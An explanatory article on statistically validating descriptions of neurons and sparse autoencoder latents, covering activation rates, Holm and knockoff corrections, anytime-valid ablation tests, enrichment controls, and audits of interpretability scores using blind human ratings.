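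On the classifier ResNet-50, the average activation rate was 86%, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. However, Ji and colleagues discard concepts that score below the average before recalculating it, which would raise the average of almost any set of scores. For example, rates of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 average 0.6, but removing the lowest raises the average to 0.8. Without this verification step, their average was 73%, which is a fairer figure to compare with 58%.

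A concept can also fail because of the generator. The average rate was 75% on a network trained on satellite photographs, compared with 84% on one trained on ordinary scenes. The generated images looked quite unlike real satellite photographs, so a low rate could reflect bad images rather than a wrong concept.

A high activation rate doesn't rule out a description that is too narrow. If a neuron is described as responding to curly-coated dogs but responds to all dogs, images of curly-coated dogs will still activate it reliably. The researcher would also need to test images of smooth-coated dogs. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) consider a description well supported only after tests with such near misses.

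Generating images, like changing a prompt, tests what activates a neuron but not how the neuron affects the network's output. Ji and colleagues also give an ablation example, in which removing a neuron that responds to cats' eyes mainly reduced accuracy on cats and their relatives.

*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) applies a similar check to text with a detection test, which uses existing passages instead of generated ones. Of 11,082 named latents, 1,772 passed. Shen then used the named latents to predict clinical trial outcomes. When the predictor used single neurons or a random dictionary instead, the share of its features that could be named roughly halved. Passing the test is therefore some evidence that training the autoencoder helped, but random directions can pass too.

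### Controlling errors across thousands of latents

When real associations are rare, chance findings can outnumber them. If only 200 of 10,000 latents have a real association with a behaviour, about 490 of the other 9,800 will pass a 5% significance threshold by chance.

The strictest corrections for multiple testing limit the chance of even one false discovery. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) applied one of these, the Holm correction, to GPT-2. The model had to complete 300 sentences in which one person gives something to another, and it named the wrong person in 61. Of 24,576 latents, 146 differed significantly between failures and successes. The latent with the strongest difference was labelled as relating to cryptographic keys and was active almost only when the object was "the keys". GPT-2 failed on 42 of those 45 sentences. Removing the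 latent did not help, and the number of correct answers on them fell from three to two. The association was not a fluke, but this did not show that the latent caused the failures.

Other methods control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of discoveries that are false. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, uses knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of the latents. A knockoff has the same correlations with the other latents as the original does, but adds no information about the label. The researcher trains a classifier on the latents and their knockoffs together, and calculates for each latent

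W = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its knockoff|

If a latent adds nothing to the prediction, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many large positive ones are false. For a 10% false discovery rate, the method uses the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active latents in one layer of Pythia-70M for association with film-review sentiment and selected 129. The rule allows at most 11 equally large negative values, because (1 + 11)/129 is 0.093.

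The 10% is an average over repetitions of the procedure, so more than 10% of these 129 latents could be false. The calculation also assumes the latents' values follow a bell curve, which is a poor fit for latents that are usually zero. Some of the other 75%, which Enkhbayar calls noise or spurious correlations, could be genuine. For example, a genuine latent for French text might not help to classify English film reviews.

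Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* controls errors in ablation tests instead. The method accumulates evidence like a series of fair bets. In a simplified version, a researcher starts with a stake of 1 and bets that removing the latent will make the correct answer less likely. A correct bet multiplies the stake by 1.5, and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.5. If the latent has no effect and both results are equally likely, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Eight correct bets in a row bring it to 25.6. The researcher can check the stake after every prompt and stop at any time, whereas doing this with an ordinary p-value would greatly increase the number of false discoveries.

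Testing many latents requires a higher threshold for each one. To accept k of 89 candidates at a 5% false discovery rate, each accepted latent must reach 89/(0.05k). For six latents, that is about 297, which takes 15 correct bets in a row.

Khera found six such latents among 89 candidates on the same kind of giving task in GPT-2, and five of the six had published interpretations that fitted the task. Knockoffs selected none on the same data, but they test association rather than the effect of removing a latent. The other 83 candidates may still matter, because ablation can miss a latent's role. Guo and colleagues point out that validation by ablation alone doesn't test other interventions, such as steering.

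Researchers often want to know how large an effect is, as well as whether it exists. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides confidence intervals that remain valid when researchers check results as they come in or direct more tests at suspected failures. Each interval applies only to the stated mix of inputs and interventions.

### Checking the causal test

Error control doesn't show whether an ablation test can detect the effects it is meant to detect. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a procedure that also checks this. The researchers trained autoencoders on two layers in each of two Pythia models. They used 60% of the text for training, 20% to associate each latent with a token, and the last 20% to test ablations, so each association was tested on text that had not been used to find it.

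The statistical test measured enrichment. If a token makes up 1% of all text but 5% of the tokens that follow a latent's activations, its enrichment is 5. A threshold of 4 rejected all 16 artificial latents the researchers had built to fail. They then removed real latents with high enrichment and checked whether this worsened predictions of the associated token more than other predictions. It did for 45% of 405 latents, but for only 0.5% of comparison latents with similar activity and a different associated token.

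To find out whether the ablation test had missed the rest, they built directions that should affect the token. In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of these directions but supported only 40% of the latents, so low sensitivity can't explain most of the shortfall. In the larger model, the built directions often had the wrong effect, so the test's sensitivity is unknown. A test that activated latents where they were normally inactive supported 65% of them, so some that failed the ablation test did have a specific effect.

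### Auditing a score with 200 ratings

People can check a statistical score without rating every latent in the dictionary. If 4,000 of 10,000 latents pass, for example, raters can examine 100 random latents that passed and 100 that failed, mixed together so that the raters can't tell which are which.

| Group | Latents | Raters accept | 95% interval | Estimated meaningful latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
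| Passed | 4,000 | 90 of 100 | 83–94% | 3,600 |
| Rejected | 6,000 | 30 of 100 | 22–40% | 1,800 |
| All | 10,000 | | | 5,400 |

The score correctly identified 3,600 of an estimated 5,400 meaningful latents, or two thirds. Allowing for sampling error, the share is roughly 60–73%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the rejected group, so extra ratings would help most in that group. At a minute each, the 200 ratings take less than three and a half hours.

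If the raters had seen only the latents that passed, they would have known that 90% were meaningful, but not whether the score had helped. If they had also accepted 90% of the latents the score rejected, the score would have done no better than picking at random. If they had accepted only 2% of those, the score would have found about 97% of the meaningful latents. The enrichment study has this gap because it reports how many high-enrichment latents passed the ablation test, but not how many low-enrichment latents would have passed with their own tokens.

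The estimate also depends on how often raters see patterns that aren't there. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' study of BERT, both annotators saw a pattern in 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. If raters accepted every meaningful latent but also 14% of the meaningless ones, only about 19% of the rejected latents would be meaningful. The estimated total of meaningful latents would fall to about 4,650, and the score's share of them would rise to 76%. An audit should therefore include some random sets of texts to measure its raters' false-positive rate.

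If the researchers change the score's threshold after seeing the ratings, they have fitted it to that sample and need a new sample to evaluate it. In *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery*, Chang, Tang and colleagues (2025) recommend setting test data aside before any other step and planning the validation in advance.

### Repeating the audit

The 90% and 30% figures apply to one dictionary. A new model, layer or discovery method can change how many latents are meaningful and how well the score identifies them. In the enrichment study, ablation supported 54% of the latents tested in layer 8 of Pythia-160M but 24% in layer 4. A researcher who audited layer 8 and applied the result to layer 4 would have expected ablation to support more than twice as many latents as it did.

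*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), a study of 3.9 million latents in six models, found that latents responding to just one token are concentrated in early layers. These are often easy to name, so raters might accept more latents from an early layer than from a later one, even if the same number in each met the score's threshold.

In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes testing whether a result carries over. Researchers would record a prediction before generating the test data, then check it on models they had not used to develop the explanation. For the audit, they could predict that raters will accept about 90% of the latents that passed in the new dictionary and 30% of those that were rejected. If raters accepted only 50 of 100 latents that passed, the researchers would know that the old estimate did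 not carry over to the new dictionary.
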